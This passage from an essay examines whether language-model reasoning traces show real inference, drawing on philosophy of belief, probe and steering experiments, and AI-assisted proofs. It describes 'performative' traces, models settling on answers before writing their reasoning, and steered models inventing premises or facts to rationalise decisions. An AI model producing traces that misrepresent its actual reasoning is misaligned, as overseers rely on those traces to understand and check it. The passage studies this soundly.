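The leaning can even conflict with the text. In another case from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, a small Llama model gave the correct option on a science question a probability of at least 0.89 through all 15 steps. But its written calculation produced 0.5 metres per second instead of the correct 1.58, and the model then wrote that its result matched none of the options. A reader would attribute different views to the model depending on whether they went by the text or the leaning.

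$p_t(a)$ also describes what the model *would* answer if someone interrupted it. A person halfway through a sum can usually guess the total if pressed, without yet believing that the guess is right. A high leaning may be a guess of this kind, which need not even be an implicit belief in Harman's sense.

### Dropping a claim without erasing it

In Harman's account, reasoning can subtract beliefs as well as add them. But a trace only grows, so a model can drop 27 only by adding words that override it. This might suggest that a model can never really subtract anything.

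I don't think this follows, and a comparison with people shows why.

When Ben gives up his belief that Anna is at home whenever her car is there, he still remembers having believed it. But he no longer holds the belief, because he doesn't use it to draw conclusions. Likewise, a claim can still appear in a trace but no longer be part of the model's view if the model has stopped using it as a premise.

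*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) offers a way to describe this by representing the current state of a piece of reasoning as a graph. The nodes are premises and conclusions, and the arrows show what the trace derived from what. A step can add, change or delete nodes. In the primes example, the step "27 = 3 × 9, drop it" would delete the node for 27 as a prime, along with the "five" that depended on it, so the graph would shrink even though the text got longer. But the graph is a reader's interpretation of the text, and the network might still use the deleted parts.

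There is evidence that language models sometimes keep using old information after it has been updated. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models lists in which each category's value kept changing, for example from "visual art: impressionism" to "visual art: baroque", and then asked for the latest values. Average accuracy was 94% when each category had appeared three times and 3% when it had appeared 300 times. More than half of the errors were old values from the right category. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that telling models to disregard outdated entries helped only marginally, whereas people can use such instructions to disregard old associations.

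These memory tests used up to hundreds of competing values, whereas a model typically retracts far fewer claims in a trace, usually with a reason. Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly as good at recalling the latest values as the first ones, while OpenAI's o1 was excellent at the first and poor at the latest. So overriding can count as Harman's subtraction only to the extent that the old claim loses its influence. One could test this by comparing the model's leanings after a retraction with its leanings after a similar trace that never made the claim. The subtraction is complete if they are the same on every question except those about the trace itself.

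### Are these really beliefs?

So far this report has used "view" as a convenient label, which leaves open whether a model believes anything. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, explain that it is hard to get from a leaning to a degree of belief because people have degrees of belief in propositions, while a model assigns probabilities to tokens. They look for a "bridge principle" to connect the two (a different kind from the ones that connect logic with belief).

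The simplest principle is that the model's degree of belief that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* is the probability of "Yes" when someone asks it. But "sure" and "absolutely" express the same answer, so their probabilities should count too. Adding them up still isn't enough, because the model also gives some probability to irrelevant words such as "triangle", and so the totals for yes and no don't add up to 1. The natural repair is to divide:

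$$cr(X) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

Here $P(\text{yes})$ and $P(\text{no})$ include all the synonyms. Suppose the model gives 0.70 to "yes", 0.18 to "no" and 0.12 to "probably". The formula yields about 0.80, but it ignores "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition. Keeling and Street see no clear way to combine the probability of a word with the degree of confidence that the word expresses. Rephrasing the question also changes the probabilities.

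A model's output probabilities also depend on temperature, a setting users can change to make the output more or less predictable. At temperature $T$, each probability becomes proportional to its original value raised to the power $1/T$. If a model gives "four" 0.80 and "five" 0.20 at the standard setting of 1, then "four" gets 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and 0.67 at temperature 2. Presumably the model doesn't become more confident when a user lowers the temperature. Keeling and Street allow that the setting used in training, typically 1, isn't arbitrary, but this alone doesn't make the resulting probabilities degrees of belief.

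So $p_t(a)$ is well defined as a measure of what a model would answer, provided that researchers keep the forcing phrase and the temperature fixed. Calling it a degree of belief takes further evidence. Smolin and Wilder provide some. For each case, they asked models 16 different questions, including requests for a probability and decisions such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They then checked whether a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all the replies. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assumed that

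$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The requirement that $\beta_j$ is positive means that a higher $z$ always makes the decision more likely. This is a demanding assumption, since a model that answered each question by its own separate rule of thumb wouldn't fit it.

The most capable models fitted it well. When Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from some of a model's replies, the estimates put pairs of its other replies in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models did worse, and often made the same decision only at a higher $z$ when the question presented it as a bet.

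How much this result shows depends on what a belief is. *Interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, and on that view the result is strong evidence. Keeling and Street think that scientists who attribute degrees of belief to models usually also mean that the models have inner states that help cause the behaviour. Smolin and Wilder leave that question open.

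Herrmann and Levinstein look for such inner states directly. They propose four conditions for counting a representation inside a model as belief-like, each of which is a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy:** it should mostly be right on matters where we would expect the model to know the truth.
- **Coherence:** it should be consistent, cover combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence.
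- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it in producing its output, so that altering it changes the output in an appropriate way.

Each of these is too weak on its own. Earlier researchers had trained probes to distinguish true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that only coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence has the same weakness, because a representation of "most Westerners believe this" could be about as coherent as a representation of "this is true".

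The momentary assessment that Yang and Jia found does well on use, since steering it changed what the models did. It does fairly well on uniformity, because the probe came from other sets of questions. But it is often inaccurate, and it contradicts the models' replies to separate questions. These problems arise partly because Yang and Jia made the test unusually hard by deliberately choosing wrong answers that the models could recognise as wrong. Still, the assessment is at best a partial belief under these conditions.

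The four conditions also concern beliefs at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein mention the standard Bayesian rule for changing beliefs, by which someone who learns $E$ should move from $P_0$ to $P_1 = P_0(\cdot \mid E)$, but they leave open whether a model must satisfy any such rule to have beliefs. Their conditions could therefore help show that a model has one belief at "five" and another at "drop it", but not that it reasoned its way from one to the other.

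### What makes a change an inference?

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts from Harman's idea of a reasoned change in view and asks what makes such a change reasoned. It can't be enough that some beliefs cause another. A habitually depressed person's thought "I am having so much fun" may directly cause the thought "Yet there is so much suffering in the world", but the person hasn't inferred the second from the first.

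Boghossian thinks the missing element is the *Taking Condition*, which says that a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. For example, someone remembers that it rained last night and knows that rain makes the streets wet. They take these facts to support the conclusion that the streets are wet, and draw it for that reason. Boghossian is interested in conscious, voluntary inference, which can still be quick.

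"Taking" is hard to define. If it is a belief that one proposition supports another, a child may lack the concepts for it, yet a child playing hide-and-seek can see a friend's bicycle by a tree and conclude that the friend must be hiding somewhere else. If it is an extra premise, it leads back to the regress in Lewis Carroll's story of the tortoise. Language models raise a further problem, because a model can write "27 = 3 × 9, which shows that 27 isn't prime" whether or not anything in it amounts to taking the first claim to support the second. Millière and Buckner consider the case for reasoning in language models tenuous on accounts this demanding.

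Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, argue that much human inference is unconscious and that the basic notion of inference should cover it. In one experiment they cite, people read "If p then q" and then saw p for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images so that they weren't aware of it. This made q easier to process, but seeing q in the same way didn't make p easier to process. The rule of modus ponens would explain this difference, but a mere association between p and q wouldn't.

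They therefore define a *bare inferential transition* as a step between thoughts that follows a logical rule built into the system and depends on how the thoughts are built from parts, as sentences are built from words. A *rich* inferential transition is one the thinker is also disposed to endorse. Inferences and associations also change in different ways. If you learn that bananas are red, you will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. An association between two thoughts doesn't respond to evidence like this, and weakens only if you repeatedly encounter one without the other.

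This account requires neither consciousness nor deliberate effort, so a language model is more likely to satisfy it. Millière and Buckner describe a network trained on simple computer programs that learned to trace a variable's value through a chain of assignments, whatever the variables and values were. This is at least close to following a formal rule. It is less clear that ordinary language models do the same. Some have a general mechanism for syllogisms, but what they have learned about the world can override it when the conclusion is implausible. The lists of numbers inside a network may also lack the sentence-like structure that the account requires.

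In the primes example, the obvious test is to change the number. If a model drops 51 after writing "51 = 3 × 17" as readily as it drops 27, and does the same with unfamiliar products, it probably relies on something general. If it succeeds only with numbers that often appear with "not prime" in its training data, association is the better explanation.

In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) describes a model as a fixed map from each text to the probabilities of the next token. He argues that what looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities in this map, with no guarantee of logical consistency. The description is correct, but a model could compute such a map by following rules or by association, so it doesn't settle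 which one a model uses. Højer also assumes that reasoning means thinking logically and systematically. Harman would reject that definition for people, because their reasoning isn't guaranteed to be consistent either.

Harman's distinction also shows a limit of the computational account. A logical rule can take a model from "27 = 3 × 9" to "27 is not prime". This contradicts the earlier list, but logic alone doesn't determine whether the model should remove 27 from the list or doubt the multiplication. Choosing between them is the part Harman calls reasoning, and a theory of bare inferential transitions does much less to explain it.

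## How does a trace differ from a finished proof?

Traces and proofs usually look different, and the two short texts about the primes between 20 and 40 show most of the differences.

### Comparing the texts

The trace contains two false assertions, that 27 is prime and that there are five primes, both later withdrawn. A proof can also contain false statements, but only as suppositions, as in a proof by contradiction, and it fails if any of its asserted steps is false.

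A trace can contain phrases like "wait" and "drop it", which don't belong in a proof because they aren't propositions. Longer traces also contain plans ("try the multiples of 3 first") and failed attempts. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* defines a long chain of thought as one with branching and backtracking as well as an unusually large number of tokens.

The proof accounts for every number in the range. The trace omits 21, 25, 33, 35 and 39, and gives no reason to think that 23 or 37 is prime. Someone who doubted that 37 is prime could check it with the proof's test, which works for every number below 49, but could learn from the trace only that the model had put 37 on the list.

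The proof could deal with the multiples of 5 before the multiples of 3 and be just as good, since its steps can come in any order as long as none relies on a later one. In the trace, "Wait" makes sense only after the mistake. A trace appears to follow the order of discovery, which mathematicians usually discard when they write up a proof.

Deleting a line also affects a proof and a trace differently. The proof has a gap if the sentence about 25 and 35 is removed. Cutting the 27 and everything about it from the trace loses only history, because the remaining "23, 29, 31, 37, so four" supports the answer as well as the original did.

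Many texts have features of both a trace and a finished proof. A mathematician may explain in a paper why the obvious approach fails, and a trace may contain a complete derivation.

### Why the form does not settle the function

Language models learn from both polished human proofs and posts in which someone works through a problem out loud, so they can imitate either. People also write and say things that look like exploration but aren't. A teacher who knows that 27 isn't prime may list it as a prime on the board, pause, and say "wait, is that right?" A model could produce the trace about the primes in the same way, having already computed the answer, "four", before writing the first word.

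A model can also find an answer by writing a finished proof. Suppose it has not yet worked out how many primes there are, and its first attempt is a tidy proof that crosses out the multiples of 2, 3 and 5 and counts what is left. In Harman's terms, the text is an argument, but writing it may well have been part of the reasoning.

Training doesn't remove the ambiguity. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes OpenAI's explanation that o1 learned through reinforcement learning "to recognize and correct its mistakes" and to change its approach when one isn't working. That fairly describes how such traces look, and the models did get better at solving problems. But a model that staged a mistake and then corrected it would also receive a reward for correct answers. The text can't show whether words like "wait" accompany a change inside the network, so answering that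 requires experiments on hidden states.

### The disproof of the unit distance conjecture

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. He showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ such pairs for some constant $c$, which grows only slightly faster than $n$, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, for some fixed $\delta > 0$. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

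This case is useful because there are several texts about the same discovery, and they are easy to mix up:

- The raw trace is what the model wrote before its answer. OpenAI has not published it.
- The model's final response is a proof about three pages long. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* reproduces it word for word, together with the prompt, and follows it with a longer exposition that people edited.
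- OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* is a summary of the trace that runs to well over 50 pages. The announcement calls it "abridged". It is the summary by two human experts mentioned earlier.
- The companion paper is by nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified proof and then comment individually on the result.

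Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reported that OpenAI hadn't released the model's original output. OpenAI had released the final response but not the trace.

#### How the proof works

Erdős's grid is easiest to understand through the Gaussian integers, the numbers $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. Each corresponds to a point $(a,b)$ in the grid. The prime 5 factors as $(2+i)(2-i)$, and dividing the first factor by the second gives $(3+4i)/5$, which has length exactly 1. So in a grid with spacing 1/5, moving 3 steps across and 4 steps up leads to a point at distance 1. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* counts 12 neighbours at distance 1 for a point in this grid, compared with 4 when the spacing is 1. Using more primes gives more directions but requires a finer grid with more points, which keeps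 the gain small.

The model's proof keeps a fixed set of $t$ primes and enlarges the number system instead. It uses a sequence of number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions with further numbers such as $i$, and it lets their size, measured by a number $f$, grow without limit. In each field, every one of the $t$ primes splits into $f$ pairs of factors like $2+i$ and $2-i$. There are $2^{tf}$ ways to choose one factor from each pair. These factors are "ideals", which needn't correspond to actual numbers, so some choices are lost. But the loss is at most a factor of $H^f$ for a constant $H$, so the number of directions of length 1 is at least

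$$\frac{2^{tf}}{H^f} = e^{\gamma f}, \qquad \gamma = t\log 2 - \log H$$

The proof then chooses the fields and primes so that $\gamma$ is positive. The numbers in each field form a grid in a high-dimensional space, and projecting a piece of this grid onto the plane gives $n$ points with at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,e^{\gamma f/2}$ pairs at distance 1. The number of points is at most $e^{Bf}$ for another constant $B$, so $e^f \geq n^{1/B}$, and the number of pairs is at least

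$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, n^{1+\gamma/(2B)}$$

The exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed amount, which contradicts the conjecture.

Someone who knows the theorems the proof relies on can check it without knowing how the model found it. The final response opens with a plan to use "a standard form of the Golod-Shafarevich argument", the part of number theory that supplies the infinite sequence of fields. It doesn't explain why anyone would look there for an answer to a question about points in the plane.

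#### The route in the summary

The prompt had asked the model to prove or refute the bound $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$, so OpenAI's summary, unlike the finished proof, begins with attempts to increase the constant $C$. For example, the model considers adding isolated points or placing several copies of the grid side by side, but both lower the constant. It then tries taking $d$ steps of length 1 in different directions and including every point reachable by some combination of them. This gives $2^d$ points but only about $\tfrac{1}{2}n\log_2 n$ pairs, fewer than the grid. The model also looks for ways to prove the conjecture, but finds that the standard methods stop at about $n^{4/3}$.

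The idea of using number fields grows out of an objection. According to the summary, the best arrangements could in principle use algebraic numbers, but these might be of enormous degree, which seems to make them useless for a proof. The summary then raises the possibility that the enormous degree might be a source of counterexamples, and continues, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

The summary also contains withdrawn claims and checks against known results. One withdrawn claim is a guess that a group of points generated by a few steps can contain only a few points at distance 1 from the origin, unless it includes an ordinary grid, which a counterexample refutes. In one of the checks, the estimates suggest that nearly all pairs of points could be at distance 1, far more than the proven limit of about $n^{4/3}$ pairs. According to the summary, the estimates must therefore leave out some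 loss.

Some of these passages explain features of the proof that look arbitrary in the finished text. For example, the final response chooses a field first and the primes $q_1, \dots, q_t$ afterwards. Some fifty pages into the summary, it becomes clear why the order matters. Choosing the primes first and then finding a field in which they all split makes $H$ so large that the gain disappears. Choosing the field first avoids this. The primes may then be gigantic, but that only increases $B$, which makes $\delta$ smaller but not zero. The difficulty had already affected an earlier estimate in the summary, which divided by a term for the primes and gave roughly the same result as Erdős's grid. The proof retains only the fact that $\delta = \gamma/(4B)$ is positive.

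The model's proof also uses many primes. Alon and colleagues explain that Sawin, after reading it, saw that a single prime is enough if high powers of its factors are allowed, and they call the model's version "unnecessarily subtle". The summary considers a single prime, but with only two choices for each pair of factors, and mentions the risk that the loss $H^f$ would then cancel the gain.

Another choice is largely unexplained in the documents. The model built its fields in steps whose sizes are powers of 3, although powers of 2 are slightly simpler to write about. Alon and colleagues call the reason unclear, and mention one line in the chain of thought about "nuisances" that disappear with 3. The final response has a similar remark in brackets. We can't tell from either document whether the model compared the two options or just took the first one that worked.

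#### What the mathematicians concluded

The nine mathematicians comment on both the route the model took and the routes a person could have taken. Arul Shankar, who comments most directly on the model, found that most of its chain of thought tries to construct a counterexample, against the prevailing opinion. It runs through many ideas quickly, then works methodically once it reaches the crucial one. He takes this as evidence of some combination of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots and a predisposition to attempt constructions. The proof alone couldn't support these claims about the model's process.

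Timothy Gowers starts from the proof instead. He and colleagues at Cambridge have been thinking about how to measure a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take $k$ bits and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly $2^k + t$, since without hints the expert could try all $2^k$ possibilities. For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample. A later one, which Sawin suggested, is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the list of hints is fairly short. But the list describes a way an expert could have found the proof, and the model may have taken a different route.

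Sawin explains why the key step is harder to find than it looks in retrospect. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix another number field and take more and more points. Every choice of field gives the same result as Erdős's grid, so there is no reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

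In OpenAI's summary, the model reaches this same obstacle. It calculates what a field of higher degree would gain and gets Erdős's result again, followed by the line "Degree has not helped yet." The next idea is that a small prime might split into many factors, which is how the proof eventually succeeds. If the summary is accurate here, the model continued past a point where mathematicians had good reasons to stop.

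The texts can also provide evidence about what the model took from earlier work. Melanie Matchett Wood points out in the paper by Alon and colleagues that when a human author fails to cite closely related work, mathematicians assume the author didn't know it, but they can't assume this about a model trained on so much of the literature. The final response doesn't mention Farshid Hajir and Christian Maire, who developed a method for building such sequences of fields, but the summary refers to "Hajir–Maire-type constructions". Victor Wang thinks the chain of thought makes it likely that the model used their work. That seems right, though the experts who rewrote the trace would have known the name too.

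#### How far to trust the summary

The summary's editors decided what to keep, and nobody outside OpenAI can compare the summary with the original. Alon and colleagues quote words from the chain of thought about algebraic numbers of enormous degree, and the same words appear in the summary. Either the editors kept some lines from the raw trace unchanged, or the mathematicians were also reading a rewritten version. If they were reading a rewritten version, Shankar's observation that most of the text is a search for a counterexample might partly reflect what the editors cut.

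On the other hand, the summary doesn't read like a tidy story made up afterwards. In its first ten pages, it describes the arrangement with $2^d$ points three times, each time giving the same reason for rejecting it. An editor who wanted an elegant account would have removed the repetition. So the summary is reasonable evidence that the model considered certain ideas, and weaker evidence of their exact order, their wording or how long the model spent on them. Even the raw trace might not fully show how the model reasoned. Gowers allows that a lot of "actual thought" may be going on behind each step of what the model presents as its chain of thought.

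The summary also covers only one successful attempt. Understanding AI reports that the model solves the problem about half the time when it has the largest token budget, and that GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, solved it with a small hint. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the problem without internet access after OpenAI's announcement. Over 15 rounds of exploration, the system passed partial results, objections and failed attempts on to the next round, and produced a 22-page draft with the same central construction. Because two different processes led to the same main idea, a reader couldn't tell from that idea alone which process had produced it.

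### Seventeen million lines, or 76,000

Some proofs are written without any attempt to help a human reader. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, and it dates to 2013 (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. There was no ordinary paper in English, only 17 million lines of code (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge explained that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

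Five days later, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten version in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the original and the compact edition. Both prove the same five theorems, stated in identical words, and depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, although the compact edition is more than 200 times shorter.

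We can't infer from either length how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. The seventeen million lines don't show how large the search was, because a finished proof leaves out the failed attempts. Its length depends on how much detail it spells out and how often it repeats itself. The short version isn't a record of the discovery, because it was written from an existing proof. The unit distance theorem is a smaller example. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a Lean version of that proof in 14,831 lines, while another team's takes roughly 33,000 and relies on the same two outside results.

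Our knowledge of the discovery comes from people's accounts, since the Lean files would look the same whether Claude had produced them over months or in an afternoon. According to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises, Alpöge spent months on repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, while most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

Checking every step of a proof doesn't make it easy to understand either. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long and still reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further statements without proving any of them outright. Good exposition puts the steps in an order that suits a reader, as the short proof about the primes does, but a proof can be complete without that order.

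### Summaries in place of raw traces

The unit distance summary was an unusual publication, but most users also see summaries rather than raw traces. The leading developers keep raw traces private, and their products show a shorter account of the model's thinking, which another model typically writes.

A summary of the trace about the primes might read:

> The model listed the primes between 20 and 40, checked the list for composite numbers, and found four.

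Everything in this summary is true of the trace, but it leaves out the wrong answer "five" and the 27 that led to it. It also makes the check sound planned, when in the trace it follows an abrupt "Wait". These changes make the summary closer to an argument for the answer than the trace was, and a reader couldn't tell from it that the model had changed its answer.

A summary can also attribute more to the model than the trace shows. For example, "The model first thought there were five primes, then realised its mistake" attributes a belief and a realisation to the model, while the trace contains only the words "so five" and a correction. Reading the raw trace avoids errors introduced by the summary, but the trace itself may still misdescribe what happened in the network. The risk of inaccurate summaries is one reason researchers who study traces often leave out OpenAI's models and work with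 models whose traces they can read in full.

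## When does a model settle on its answer?

If a model settles on "four" before it writes anything about the primes, the trace can't have produced that answer by a change in view. The slip with 27 and its correction would at most check an answer the model already had. So we need to know how early a model's answer appears and whether the trace could still change it.

An answer can appear in a model's hidden states before the model writes any reasoning. *MicroLens* (2026) presents a viewer that translates hidden states into words. In one example, Gemma-3-4B was asked to think step by step and name the capital of the country where a certain landmark stands. At the question mark, the top-ranked word was "Canberra" from layer 25 of 34 onwards. The model wrote "Australia" only much later. The trace can't have put "Canberra" there, since later tokens don't affect the hidden states of earlier ones.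 But it is unclear whether "Canberra" was already the model's answer or just a word that the question made likely.

### Probes, forced answers and steering

To train a probe, researchers run a model on many questions. For each one they record the hidden state at a chosen token, such as the last token before the trace, and the answer the model eventually gives. The simplest probe for yes-or-no questions averages the hidden states that came before each answer and takes the difference:

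$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The more closely the hidden state for a new question points in the direction of $w$, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". A common measure of success is the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random "yes" case than to a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

Forced answering means stopping the trace and making the model answer in order to measure the leaning $p_t(a)$, as in the primes example. It needs no training, but it can't distinguish a conclusion from a guess.

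A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses, so researchers test for this by steering. They add $\alpha w$ to the hidden states while the model writes, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and see whether the answer flips. A strong push in any direction can disrupt a model, so they compare the result with a push of the same size in a random direction. They can also remove a direction. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, removing the direction for the answer changed whether the model was right in up to 55% of cases for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the ProsQA test, and in up to 23% for a smaller Qwen model on mathematics.

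### Before the first word of the trace

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the trace. They used five fairly small models that follow instructions but have no special training to write long traces. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, for example whether a sentence about a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone contains an anachronism. These are averages over the five models:

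| Task | AUC before the trace | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 78% | 80% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 86% | 86% |
| Judging sentences about sport | 0.910 | 72% | 82% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 69% | 78% |

The top two rows are what we would expect if the model settled on its answer before writing the trace. The probe predicts the answer almost perfectly, and writing a trace hardly helps. In logical deduction the probe does much worse and the trace helps, so the model probably works out much of the answer as it writes. Sport fits less neatly, because the trace helps about as much as it does in logical deduction even though the probe can predict most answers in advance. An AUC of 0.91 still leaves room for the trace to change a fair number of answers.

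Cox and colleagues then steered the models along $w$ at every token after the prompt. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than steering along random directions did. The random steering tended to level off at flipping around half of the answers, as would happen if the model were guessing. The difference between $w$ and the random directions was clearest in the two largest models.

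Some of the flipped answers came with false premises. A steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then judged a sentence about him accordingly. Other flipped answers came with true premises that didn't support the conclusion. One model restated that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand and then concluded that "Limes is the cheapest" is implausible.

Cox and colleagues argue that inventing a suitable premise takes intact reasoning, so the steering can't simply have broken the models. That is true of the Messi trace, but many others were less coherent. In a random sample of 200 traces with flipped answers, an AI judge found 47 in which a false premise supported the answer and 40 in which the premises were true but didn't support it. In 108, more than half the sample, the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them. These incoherent traces became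 more common as the steering got stronger.

The steering results are also hard to interpret because, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge, steering continued up to the token where the model wrote its answer. It could have changed that word directly rather than through an earlier decision. They also tried GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. On this model, the probe worked well only on anachronisms, and steering had hardly more effect than pushing in random directions. They suspect that reasoning models determine more of their answers in the trace.

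But some choices can be predicted in advance in reasoning models too. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B choose between calling a tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. A probe applied just before the first token of the trace predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The predictions got noticeably worse about 5% of the way into the trace, then recovered and were almost perfect by the end. The first and last predictions agreed in over 80% of cases.

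Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of these choices, according to the paper's abstract. Steering GLM towards tool calls on one benchmark produced the highest figure. Steering it away from them on the other benchmark flipped only 11%, even at full strength. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none of the choices.

In one case the user wrote "play baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3 normally explained that it couldn't play songs. When researchers steered it towards calling the tool, it argued that the user might want the song, that the tool might be the way to play it, and that it should set the volume to 100. Such invention was typical when Qwen3 was steered towards tool calls. Two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases on one benchmark where steering flipped the model's decision, and in 53 of them the model had invented facts,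 values or intentions to support the call.

Esakkiraja and colleagues read such traces as rationalising a decision that the steering had imposed. But whether to call a tool depends largely on whether any listed tool fits the request, and the model can assess that while it processes the prompt. The probe may have detected this assessment rather than a decision. If so, steering would have made the volume tool seem suitable, and the trace would be poor reasoning from a distorted assessment. In Harman's terms, steering would have changed a belief, and the model would have worked out in the trace what to do about it.

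A model's decision about whether to act isn't always predictable early in the trace. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports on a model whose choice between acting and abstaining was hard to predict from its hidden states until three-quarters of the way through. Up to that point, the AUC was between 0.64 and 0.68, no better than a prediction from the text alone. It reached 0.976 at the end, but by then the hidden states may contain information copied from the explanation the model has just written, so the high AUC doesn't show that the explanation gives the real reason.

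Traces can also fail to correct a bad first answer. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an open-weight model had to say whether to walk or drive. Driving was correct, but the model chose walking in 194 of 210 runs. The failure rate was between 85% and 100% with extended thinking turned on, about the same as without it. These results are consistent with the model fixing its answer early, but also with it making the same mistake afresh in each trace.

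### Early answers on easy questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B throughout their traces. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and often requires only recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level science questions.

At each point they predicted the final answer in three ways. The first was a probe that takes in the hidden states of the whole trace so far and learns which ones to give weight to. They chose this kind because a probe on a single token performed near chance. The second was forced answering. The third was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given only the text and had to name the answer that the trace so far indicated, or reply "N/A" if there wasn't one.

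On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the reader model reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance for R1 and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call a trace *performative* when the model keeps deliberating in words without revealing that it is already confident internally. This definition requires only a mismatch between the text and the model's internal confidence, not pretence.

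To put a number on this, they compared how fast the curves rise:

$$|\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{reader}}|$$

Each $\Delta$ is the slope of an accuracy curve that was smoothed and then measured at every 5% of the trace. If the probe goes from 90% to 92% over some stretch while the reader model goes from 20% to 60%, the slopes are very different, because the text is revealing an answer that the probe could already read. If both go from 40% to 60%, the difference is zero. For R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA.

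These numbers support a real contrast between the two sets of questions, but two curves that rise in parallel score zero on this measure even if one is always far above the other. GPT-OSS shows a smaller contrast than R1, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so text and hidden states don't always match on harder questions.

Model size has a similar effect. On MMLU, the probe could read the answers of larger DeepSeek-R1 models earlier in the trace. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Results for the 7, 14 and 32-billion-parameter models were similar to one another, and for the full 671-billion-parameter model accuracy was high almost immediately. A small model may have to work out an answer that a large one can recall from memory.

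Stopping the trace early tests whether the rest was needed. The researchers stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's prediction as the answer. This kept 97% of the original performance and used 68% fewer tokens.

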